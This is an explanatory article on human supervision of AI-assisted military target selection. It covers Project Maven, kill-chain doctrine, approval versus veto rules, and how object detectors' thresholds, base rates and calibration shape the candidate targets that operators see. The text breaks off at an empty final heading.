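# Human-on-the-loop target selection in automated vision-based detection systems

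## What it means for a person to supervise target selection

Automated vision-based target detection uses computer vision software to search drone video and satellite images for things that an armed force may want to attack. The software marks each object it finds, such as a tank or a missile launcher, and passes it to a person. A marked object that nobody has yet approved for attack is a candidate target.

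Some systems take no action against a candidate target until a person approves it. Others proceed toward an attack on their own unless the person stops them. Strictly speaking, only the second kind is human-on-the-loop target selection, though public writing often uses the phrase for both.

### Project Maven

Maven, the best-known system of this kind, exists because the United States military had more imagery than its analysts could review. Its drones filmed constantly over Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of that footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. There is no precise public figure for the backlog, but CSIS gives a commercial comparison. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite imaging company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of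 the company's imagery. Maxar sells imagery, and not all of it needs review, but the figure gives a rough sense of the problem's scale.

In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, commonly called Project Maven, to apply machine learning to the video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against its involvement in military AI. Palantir, a data integration and analytics company, joined shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since.

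The work then grew well beyond drone video. "Maven" now refers to the whole Pentagon program, including the vision models that detect targets. The Maven Smart System is software on Palantir's platform that shows those detections on a map and links them to strike planning. It is a decision-support system, meaning that it makes recommendations and a person decides. CSIS reports that human analysts are still responsible for checking the models' labels. The combatant commands and NATO allies use the system, and American forces relied on it in the 2026 war in Iran. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg told Pentagon officials that the system would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program in the Pentagon's budget.

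### The kill chain

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. American doctrine lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force Chief of Staff, who predicted in October 1996 that it would soon be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

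In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the six steps belong to dynamic targeting, which handles targets found too late to include in the regular plan. The sequence may have to finish within minutes. Suppose a drone is filming a road outside a town when a truck with a rocket launcher on its bed drives into view.

Finding the truck means only detecting it. A vision model running on the video draws a box around it and attaches a label such as "rocket launcher." Previously, an analyst did this or nobody did. The Air Force tells commanders to decide beforehand which places and kinds of target matter, and not to ask for "unfocused detection." That advice matters more now because a model that scans every frame makes unfocused detection easy. This step yields only a potential target, which goes forward for investigation.

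Fixing the truck means confirming that it is a launcher worth attacking and determining its exact location. Staff point more sensors at it, perhaps diverting a second drone from another task, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. Then they track it. If the truck enters a tunnel and a truck comes out, they may have to fix it again, or find it again, because the truck that came out may not be the one they identified.

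People make most of the decision in the fourth step, which is also called "target." Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how American forces may fight. They estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon, and get approval from someone with the authority to give it. The commander of the air forces in an operation may delegate that authority to the chief of the combat operations division, but certain sensitive targets require approval from above the commander of the entire joint force. The analyst who accepts the model's label and the officer who approves the strike may therefore be different people, even though the term "the operator" suggests only one.

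To engage, staff confirm again that the truck is hostile and send the order to the weapon's crew, who must receive and understand it. Sensors then collect new data on the truck, which is used to assess whether the strike worked and whether to recommend another.

The Air Force describes the sequence as iterative and sometimes parallel. An armed drone that detects the truck with its own camera can complete the "find" and "fix" steps almost simultaneously, and may then go through "target" and "engage" without a lengthy approval process. When steps merge like this, people have fewer separate chances to stop the strike.

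### Detecting, identifying and deciding

When people say that an AI "picked a target," they usually combine acts that are separate steps in the kill chain. Detecting a truck, for example, means noticing that there is an object of a certain kind on the road. Identifying it means establishing what it is and whose it is. Deciding that forces may attack it requires a judgment about orders, law and consequences, which cannot be made by observing the truck alone.

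Identification involves several questions. Under Air Force doctrine, staff first establish whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, where possible, what its operators intend. They might infer intent from the object's course relative to friendly troops. A vision model trained on pictures of vehicles helps mainly with the type. If both armies drive the same type of truck, correctly labeling a truck doesn't establish which army it belongs to.

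Doctrine also distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which a sensor can register, from its functional characteristics, meaning what it does for the enemy and how active it is. Functional characteristics are often hard to establish because they mostly can't be observed directly. The launcher on the truck bed is a physical characteristic, while whether it still works and whether its unit is still fighting are functional ones. Yet the Air Force holds that a target matters only because of its function, that is, what it enables the enemy to do.

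Even if the staff get all of this right, they still need what the Air Force calls target validation, a check that attacking the truck serves the commander's objectives and complies with the rules of engagement and the law of war, that they have its location right, and that the strike will not disrupt other friendly operations. Positive identification is necessary for a valid target but not sufficient, so they can identify a launcher in a hospital courtyard perfectly and still have no permission to hit it.

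The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement." The phrase "for engagement" means that selection is the choice of something to attack, and determining what an object is does not amount to that choice.

The same directive limits how broadly a person can select targets. An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group," such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify, so an officer who tells a weapon to attack all trucks of one type has not selected, in the Department's sense, any particular truck it attacks.

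Even this line can be unclear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A person selected the formation, but the directive's definition does not settle whether that selection still holds after the tanks scatter, allowing the swarm to hunt for them one by one.

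### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers picture an automated system as a loop from observing to acting and back, and describe a person's role by their position relative to that loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines these positions in terms that carry over well to targeting. With a human in the loop, the system takes no action without a person's approval, which suits separate decisions with plenty of time between them. With a human on the loop, the system acts independently while a person receives updates and gives guidance, which suits events too fast for anyone to approve each action. With a human out of the loop, the system may get some initial guidance and then acts alone, for instance where regular communication is impossible.

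For an attack, a human is in the loop if the system attacks a target only after a person has approved it, and on the loop if the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09. Human in the loop corresponds to a "semi-autonomous" weapon, human on the loop to an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, and human out of the loop to full autonomy.

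The directive's glossary defines operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, those with an override, although the primer presents them as separate from fully autonomous weapons. US policy therefore treats a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, however closely the human watches. A weapon with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target, even if software finds a truck, tracks it, cues it to the operator and times the shot.

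These terms describe whole systems, but for a single candidate it is more useful to describe the rule that moves it forward. Under selection by approval, a candidate goes forward only if the operator accepts it, while under selection by veto it goes forward unless the operator stops it in time.

Approval and veto rules produce different outcomes when the operator does nothing. If the system draws a box around a truck while the operator is busy with another screen, or just as the radio link drops, the attack proceeds under a veto rule but not under an approval rule. One kill chain can contain both rules. For example, a system could add candidates to a target list unless an analyst removes them, but fire at none of them until an officer approves. Saying whether a human is "in the loop" of such a system is therefore not very useful without specifying which step.

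Companies and officials do not always use the term "on the loop" accurately. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop," which should mean that the drone attacks unless someone stops it. But as Just Security points out, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. If so, the drone waits for approval, and the accurate term is "in the loop."

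The Pentagon's own usage has also shifted. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, covers an April 2026 revision of American joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon has not released publicly. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop," meaning that "a human initiates actions," and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

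Whether a person initiates a strike is a different test from whether a person approves it. If a vision model picks a truck out of the video unprompted and an officer then approves the strike, the officer is in the loop by Hobbs and Li's definition, but the software initiated the process, so someone could truthfully describe the system either way.

### When approval and veto converge

Approval and veto belong to one subject because they can have the same result in practice. Approval is a meaningful check only if the operator thinks about the decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in which the United States argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any. The United States concluded that human control and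 human judgment are different things, and that automation can sometimes serve judgment. If an operator has accepted every candidate all morning and accepts a truck without looking, the truck goes on the approved list, just as it would under a veto system if nobody vetoed it.

A veto can give a person little control if there is too little time to use it. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two weapons that each choose their own specific target after a person has set the initial terms. Nobody can override Weapon A. An operator can override Weapon B but has very little time to do so, and they ask whether a human really controls it. If the operator has less time than it takes to look at the target, they are out of the loop in practice, even if the manual describes them as on it. Much of the argument over "meaningful human control" concerns cases like this. Under that standard, people should have enough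 understanding, time and power over an attack to answer for it.

The choice between requiring approval and allowing a veto still matters. A supervisor with several minutes, a clear picture and only a few candidate targets may well exercise more judgment through a veto than a hurried officer does through an approval button. But if the supervisor is absent or the radio link fails, an attack that requires approval stops, whereas one subject only to a veto goes ahead.

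## How a vision model turns images into candidate targets

A vision model runs the same calculation on every part of an image, whatever that part shows. For each part, it produces numbers that measure how closely the pixels match the kinds of object in its training images. A few rules then turn those numbers into the boxes and labels that an operator sees on objects such as trucks.

### Training on labeled images

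Engineers call this task object detection. The software, called a detector, learns from examples to identify what is in an image and where. People make these examples by drawing a rectangle around each object of interest in a large set of images and giving it a class from a fixed list. The list can be quite broad. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, buys detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars from Maxar, according to Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*.

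During training, the detector proposes boxes and classes for images that people have already labeled. A program measures how far the proposals are from the human labels and slightly adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the detector can mark objects in unlabeled images, but it can only use the classes on its list. If the list includes "truck" but not "rocket launcher," the detector will either label a launcher as a truck or another listed class, or miss it.

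Training also needs images of things that look like targets but aren't. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper by NGA's former director for analysis, argues that these negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones. For a launcher detector, a negative example might be a logging truck. Without enough such images, the detector may learn that any long object on a truck bed is a launcher.

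Good labels have been hard to get. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, described the early attempts in an interview with The Wire China. The Maven team first used volunteers from the military services, but their labels were inconsistent, and some volunteers got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. Manson says labeling problems persist even though NGA now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

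A detector learns the mistakes in its training labels, and engineers then usually test it on images that people labeled in the same way. If the labelers consistently mistook one vehicle for another, the detector can repeat their mistake and still get a perfect score.

### Small objects in very large images

In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, compared his agency's task with that of an airport passport camera. A traveler's face fills about 80% of the camera's view. An object that NGA needs to identify from space fills about 0.02%, and its owner may be trying to hide it.

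In a high-definition video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 0.02% is about 415 pixels, or a square roughly 20 pixels wide. In COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, objects under 32 by 32 pixels count as small. Much of what military detectors are used to find is therefore small enough to be a hard case in ordinary computer vision.

The size of satellite images is another problem. At 30 centimeters per pixel, about the sharpest resolution that commercial satellites offer, a seven-meter tank is about 23 pixels long. An image covering six kilometers by six kilometers is 20,000 pixels wide, but a detector may accept an input only 640 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole image to fit would make the tank less than one pixel long.

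Instead, software cuts the image into tiles at full resolution, runs the detector on each tile, and converts the resulting boxes back to positions in the full image. The tiles overlap so that a truck on the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. With tiles 640 pixels wide and an overlap of 128 pixels, this image needs 1,521 tiles. Each tile takes computing time and adds another chance of a false alarm. Tiling also removes context, since a tile may show a row of trucks but not the factory gate two tiles away that would help explain them.

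Detectors come in three main families. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out regions that might contain an object of any class, then classify each region and refine its box. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series, predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video and often small enough to run on a drone. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, compare all parts of the image with one another and output a set of boxes directly. One-stage detectors used to be less accurate than two-stage detectors, but newer designs have narrowed the gap.

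Small objects are difficult for all three. As an image passes through a detector, the layers summarize neighboring pixels into increasingly coarse grids. If each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, a vehicle 20 pixels long takes up little more than one cell, and most of its shape is lost. Engineers can keep finer grids for longer, which takes more computation. They can also use a sharper camera or fly the drone lower to capture detail that no detector could restore afterward.

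### Boxes, scores and duplicates

For each detection, the model outputs the position and size of a box, a class label, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The raw output is messy. One truck may produce a dozen slightly different boxes, so the software needs a way to tell when two boxes cover the same thing. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

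IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a truck's true box is 20 pixels by 10, and a detector places a box of the right size 5 pixels too far along the truck's length. The boxes share 150 pixels and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. Engineers commonly count a detection as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5, so this one passes. With an error of 7 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.48 and the detection fails. For a truck ten times as long and wide in the image, the 5-pixel error would leave the IoU at about 0.95.

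Published test scores for small objects therefore partly measure how accurately the detector places its boxes. A detector can fail the test with a box that is still accurate enough to direct an analyst to the right truck. Aiming a weapon may require a more accurate box than the test does.

Most detectors use non-maximum suppression to remove duplicate boxes. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence score and deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set IoU. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring remaining box until it has kept or deleted every box. This works well for a lone truck on a road, but when trucks are parked close together at an angle, the upright boxes around neighboring trucks can overlap so much that the software deletes the box around a real truck as a duplicate. Detectors for aerial images often use rotated boxes to avoid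 this. DETR was designed to output one box per object and skip the deletion step.

The last rule is the threshold, the confidence score below which the system doesn't show a detection. The remaining detections are the candidate targets. The threshold is easy to overlook because the screen doesn't show what was removed. If the threshold is 0.5 and the launcher scores 0.48, the operator sees the road without the launcher.

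### Following an object through video

A video is a series of still images, and a basic detector treats each one separately. Maven's first detectors did this in Somalia. As Manson explained to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, a detector might find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks flickered on and off. The marks also appeared on everything, and the analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software.

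An object whose score hovers around the threshold will flicker even if it is in plain view. A truck that scores 0.52, 0.47 and 0.55 in three consecutive frames appears, vanishes and reappears. A tracking program reduces this flicker by using the truck's recent movement to predict where its box should be in the next frame, then looking for a new detection that overlaps the prediction. If it finds one, it treats the detection as the same truck. If it doesn't, it can keep the track for a few frames before dropping it.

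Tracking also lets the system combine evidence across frames. If a detector finds a truck in 60% of frames and its misses are unrelated, it has only about a 1% chance of missing the truck in five consecutive frames. But the misses usually are related, since a tree that hides the truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next. False alarms are usually related too. Tracking removes a false launcher that appears in a single frame, but if a parked crane looks like a launcher from that angle, the tracker will follow the crane for as long as the drone circles.

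When two similar vehicles pass close together or go under a bridge, the tracking program may swap their identities, so that a label an analyst checked on one vehicle ends up on the other.

### Why rare targets produce false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a detector does its job. Recall is the share of real targets that it marks, and precision is the share of marked objects that are real targets:

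Recall = targets marked ÷ all targets present

Precision = targets marked ÷ all objects marked

Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects that a detector might mark, and 50 of them are targets. A detector with 90% recall finds 45 of the targets. If it also wrongly marks 1% of the 9,950 non-targets, it produces about 100 false alarms. The operator therefore receives about 145 candidates, of which 45 are real, for a precision of about 31%.

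The detector in this example is good, but its precision is low because non-targets outnumber targets 199 to 1. Even a small error rate on non-targets therefore produces many false alarms. If the same detector searched an area where 5,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, it would find 4,500 of them and raise 50 false alarms, so its precision would be about 99%. If only 5 were targets, its precision would be about 4%. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a province where tanks are rare.

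Raising the threshold means fewer non-targets are wrongly marked, but more targets are missed. The table shows this with invented but plausible numbers for the original 50 targets. The low threshold catches 98% of targets and wrongly marks 5% of non-targets, while the high threshold catches 70% and wrongly marks 0.1%.

| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
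| Low | 49 | 1 | about 500 | about 9% |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | about 100 | about 31% |
| High | 35 | 15 | about 10 | about 78% |

The best row depends on how the candidates will be used. A commander who fears a hidden missile launcher may accept 500 false alarms if analysts have time to check them. If the candidates feed a fast approval process, those false alarms endanger anyone near the wrongly flagged objects. To reduce false alarms without missing more targets, engineers need a better detector or more information about each object. To reach 90% precision while still finding 45 targets, this detector could make only 5 false alarms, about one-twentieth of its current number.

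A person who approves or rejects candidates can throw out false alarms but never sees the missed targets, because the detector doesn't mark them. To find those, someone would have to search the raw imagery, which is the work the detector was supposed to replace.

An accuracy figure for a detector of rare objects can hide all of this, and it means little unless the person quoting it says what they counted. If accuracy means the share of all objects that the detector treats correctly, the detector in the example is 99% accurate. A broken detector that never marks anything would score 99.5%, because it would be wrong only about the 50 targets.

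### What a confidence score means

A confidence score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the object is a target only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 90% of the detections scored 0.9 are correct. Detectors are often overconfident because training rewards high scores for right answers without forcing the scores to match how often detections are correct. Engineers can correct this by comparing the scores with results on a test set and rescaling the scores to match.

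The correction holds only while conditions stay like those of the test. Suppose half the objects in the test set were targets, and the engineers rescaled the scores so that detections scored 0.9 were right 90% of the time. If the detector is then used where only 50 in 10,000 objects are targets, and nothing else about the images has changed, there are 199 non-targets for every target instead of one. Among detections scored 0.9, the ratio of targets to non-targets falls from 9:1 to 9:199, so a detection still scored 0.9 is now right about 4% of the time.

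An operator can't make this correction by eye, and Pierson writes that there is limited military doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. She wants clear rules for how a model's uncertainty and errors carry through into analysts' reports. Without such rules, two analysts can treat the same confidence score of 0.9 differently.

### Where detectors break

Images in the field often differ from the training images, and a model's performance can drop drastically when they do. According to Pierson, the automatic target recognition software of the 1980s and 1990s was unreliable when weather, lighting or terrain changed. Today's models learn from far more data, but Maven's history shows that they can fail in the same way.

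Maven's early training video came mostly from drones over the Middle East. Manson told The Wire China that once the models worked well enough in desert conditions, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the background was largely green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the models were poor at recognizing tanks and couldn't recognize objects in the snow. They also couldn't detect when a tank had lost its turret, so they couldn't be used to judge whether a strike had worked.

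The military responded by collecting new satellite images, including images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies that built the models retrain them. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover. But Manson points out that the fix took time, and delay is most dangerous in the opening days of a war. A force can prepare for one theater in advance, as the US began to do in 2023 by collecting images of Chinese vessels. Even there, she says, accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, and a drop of ocean spray can disrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

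Administrative rules also make retraining slower than it needs to be. Pierson describes approval processes that freeze a model at the moment of purchase, and security classification rules that routinely keep developers from seeing the images they need. An enemy can repaint or modify its vehicles without facing the same delays.

Partial cover causes failures that are harder to notice. A truck under trees may show only its cab and a strip of its bed. Training the model on partly hidden vehicles helps up to a point, but when too little of the truck is visible, that part could belong to almost anything. The score then falls below the threshold, and the system doesn't flag the truck as a candidate.

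Camouflage is designed to make a real target look less like its class, which lowers recall. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ukrainian drone developer Ihor Matviyuk says automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is a practitioner's rough estimate, not a test result, but it comes from a war in which both armies have strong reasons to hide from drones. The same software could easily score much higher in a test on vehicles parked in the open.

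Decoys lower precision. A convincing dummy tank looks like a tank, so the label "tank" is, in a sense, correct for the image. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help much, since a good decoy gets a high score. It is usually exposed by other kinds of evidence, such as the absence of heat, movement or radio traffic.

### How accurate Maven is

Few figures for Maven's accuracy are public, and they measure different things. The earliest is from the first combat trials, for which the Maven team sent a detector to the Middle East in December 2017 to work on video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing the news site Defense One, reports that within a week the detector was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy.

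Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. This may be consistent with the claim of "80% accuracy", even apart from the difference in location. The Somalia figure describes precision. If "80% accuracy" meant that the detector found 80% of the objects present, one model could have produced both figures, much like the detector in the example above with 90% recall and 31% precision. A detector can also find things that people miss even when most of its detections are wrong. During one live raid in Somalia, a Maven detector detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

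The most often quoted figure for Maven's accuracy, about 60%, comes from Bloomberg. In spring 2024, a news report on Nordot relayed Bloomberg's numbers for identifying a tank in various types of imagery. Soldiers were right 84% of the time and Maven closer to 60%, falling to 30% in snow. The original source is almost certainly Manson's 2024 Bloomberg feature, "AI Warfare Is Already Here." She told Hendrix that she began reporting on Maven in about 2023, and that around then the Army's 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System, so the 60% probably describes models from about 2023.

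The number also covers only tanks, not trucks, people or buildings. "Correctly identify" could mean finding a tank somewhere in a large image or naming a vehicle that someone had already pointed out, which is much easier. Under either meaning, the number doesn't measure how many other objects the model wrongly labeled as tanks, so nobody can use it to estimate how many false alarms an operator would face.

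Two years later, in March 2026, Livingstone gave the same figure for Maven, roughly 60%, and credited it to Defense Department data. It may come from a newer test with the same result, but the match suggests that Livingstone was repeating the old figure. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement of the software that American forces used in Iran that spring.

The human score of 84% also deserves some suspicion. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to say whether its models were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Someone evidently produced a baseline later, at least for tanks, but a score from one set of soldiers and images may not hold for tired analysts on a night shift.

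Maven's supporters also objected that the comparison ignores how a model can cover vast areas that no human could. A detector that is worse than a person at each image can indeed still find more targets overall. Suppose that analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the available images, and that the tanks are spread evenly across the images. At 84%, the analysts would find about 8% of all the tanks, while a model that scans every image at 60% would find 60% of them. This example treats both scores as recall and ignores the work of checking the model's false alarms. Wider coverage is a reason to use the detector to direct a person's attention, but not to trust it over a person who is looking at the same image.

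NGA has disclosed more about its models' speed than about their accuracy. When The Cipher Brief asked Whitworth how the agency's work with AI was progressing, he said the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly NGA runs its models, and he gave a figure for that. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives that Maven has helped military commands with, including improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. The page gives no accuracy score and does not make clear whether the models have reached that level.

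The agency has at least begun to test models formally, through a pilot accreditation program with written evaluation criteria and a standardized model card, a short document describing the model's purpose and performance. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, NGA has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. To be useful to an operator, the card would need more than a single percentage. It would need to list precision and recall for each class of object, broken down by terrain, season and sensor, along with how common the targets were in the test.

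Pierson regards the technology as mature and blames slow adoption mainly on institutions. Her view is easier to accept for monitoring than for targeting. An analyst can tolerate a few wrong bounding boxes when noticing that forty vehicles have arrived at a base since yesterday. Pierson acknowledges that targeting requires much more specific labels, and that the data for them is hard to obtain and keep current.

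### What an image cannot show

Her example is the difference between two Russian-designed tanks, the T-72 and the T-90. The label "tank" is often enough for general analysis, but confusing the two in targeting can have operational and legal consequences and can affect escalation. Both armies in Ukraine use the T-72, so even a correct "T-72" label doesn't show which side the tank belongs to.

A detector learns from labels made by people looking at images, so more training won't supply information that the images don't contain. The labelers could mark a truck, and perhaps a flag or painted symbol if the image was sharp enough, but they couldn't see who owned an unmarked truck, what its driver had orders to do, or whether its crates held rockets or flour. A detector trained on their labels may pick up patterns that correlate with enemy ownership, such as a certain type of truck near a certain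 front line. Inferring ownership from those patterns is a guess based on past cases, and it fails when a farmer owns the same type of truck.

The missing information has to come from outside the image. Whitworth, who had worked in targeting for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that he looks for several overlapping sources that point to the same identification. NGA is testing models that combine imagery with text for this purpose. Intercepted radio traffic might tie the truck to an enemy rocket unit, or a report from the ground might show that it belongs to a relief agency.

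Even then, forces may not be allowed to attack the truck. A detector has no class for "lawful target," and engineers couldn't sensibly add one, because the same truck can stop being a lawful target when its crew surrenders.

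## How candidates reach the operator and what counts as selecting one

Maven's early detections went to staffs that had no good way to act on them. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that the program began with the belief that giving soldiers AI would be enough. The models could detect cars and people, but the technology publication Pirate Wires reports that the staffs still worked with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email. Stanley concluded that the real problem was the workflow.

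The Maven Smart System moved that workflow onto a map. Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, had imagined a digital map with white dots, where a user would click on a dot, take its coordinate and target it. Although Defense One (2026) lists generating targets among Maven's core functions, the vision models generate only candidates. People turn some of these into targets through a series of clicks, each time choosing from options the software has already narrowed down.

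### What is on the screen before anyone clicks

If the truck with the rocket launcher drives into view again, a vision model detects it in the live video, and according to CSIS, it appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones such as hospitals and schools. The colors seem to vary. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an automated summary of Stanley's talk with stills from his demonstration, describes red boxes around vehicles. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson explained that each dot on the map has an elevation, a coordinate, a description of the object and an indication of whether it is friendly or hostile.

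Before an analyst sees a truck in the video, other people have decided where the drone would fly and how high to set the threshold. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, reports that users can also choose which algorithms to run on the sensor data. A different algorithm may put boxes around different objects in the same video.

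The list of labels also limits what the analyst can learn from a box. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, an early contractor, found subclasses so hard to identify that it cut its model's list to two, people and vehicles. The military had wanted to tell men, women and children apart, but the label "person" did not distinguish them. Manson stresses that this was an early case and that the algorithms have since improved.

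The friend-or-foe marking needs more caution than the vehicle type because it can't come from the image alone, and a dot that shows only the result doesn't show whether it came from other data or from someone's judgment. The blue boxes can cover only places that someone has recorded, so a clinic that opened last month and isn't in the database yet appears on the map as an ordinary building.

### From a box to a card on a board

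In Stanley's demonstration, right-clicking on the vehicle opened a menu with the option "Nominate to board." Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, a critical essay that draws on product demonstrations, conference talks and military training material, counts three clicks to turn a point on the map into a formal detection in the targeting workflow. Staff used to do this by moving information by hand between eight or nine systems.

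The board looks like office project-management software. Each target is a card that moves from left to right through columns for the stages of an attack. In the demonstration, these included columns for targets waiting for a weapon, targets with a weapon assigned, strikes in progress, and strikes awaiting a damage assessment. Users can approve, reject and prioritize targets.

Turning the truck into a card makes it easier to handle, but the next person has less basis for questioning the identification because they may see only a type, a coordinate and a place in the queue. The analyst saw a small, perhaps blurry vehicle in moving video. Probasco reports that the system adapts its interface to each user's role and security clearance, so two people deciding about the same truck may have different information.

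Similar problems existed before Maven. Artificial Bureaucracy cites Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studied how American staffs built their target files. He found that once a target had its own PowerPoint slide, people became less willing to question the assumptions behind it, partly because of the work they had put into it. A card takes only three clicks to make, so staff may find it easier to drop a weak candidate, but they will also find it easier to add one.

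### Choosing a weapon and ordering the strike

Once the truck is on the board, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it. CSIS says users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley said that during the war Maven identified the best-placed unit for a target and generated attack plans that included the munitions.

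In the demonstration, commanders could adjust the weight given to each criterion. Changing the weights can change which option ranks first, even if nothing on the battlefield has changed. Suppose the software scores each option from 0 to 1 for speed and for how well its munition suits the target, then takes a weighted average. A drone scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for its munition, while an artillery battery scores 0.4 and 0.9. If speed counts for 70%, the drone ranks first, 0.78 to 0.55. If the munition counts for 70%, the artillery ranks first, 0.75 to 0.62. An officer who takes the top option also accepts the weights, perhaps without knowing what they are.

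Flecto lists the criteria as time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and "AGM Match." AGM probably stands for attack guidance matrix, a commander's table of how to attack each type of target. None of these names refers to civilian harm, so staff presumably have to weigh that separately.

The top match in the demonstration was a Stryker armored vehicle with a machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. A setting called "Continuous Optimization" kept updating the ranking, which is useful if a drone runs low on fuel. But the top option when an officer clicks may differ from the one the staff discussed a minute earlier.

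The user can then order the strike and watch its effects through the same interface. Artificial Bureaucracy says that, depending on the user, the system either sends the choice to an officer for approval or moves it straight to execution.

Palantir has also described a more direct connection between the software and the weapon. In an example from *Special Report*, Rozouvan's Janes article based on conversations with the company in May 2026, a message goes to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot then only has to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved a target and passed it on with a phone or tablet.

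### Which click selects the target

Under Directive 3000.09, selecting a target means identifying it "for engagement." The most sensible reading is that this happens when a person with the authority to do so decides to attack this particular truck. The same click can therefore be a nomination by a junior analyst or a selection by a commander. An analyst who confirms the label "rocket launcher" has only said what the truck is, and one who nominates it has suggested an attack that someone else may still refuse. An officer choosing a weapon normally assumes the truck is a target.

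In the Janes example, the soldier with the tablet selects the target if he has the authority to do so, and the pilot has the last chance to stop the attack. That chance is much less useful if the pilot sees only a coordinate.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make "final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). That could be true of every strike even if software had picked the few vehicles, out of several thousand, that any human considered.

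### When nobody answers

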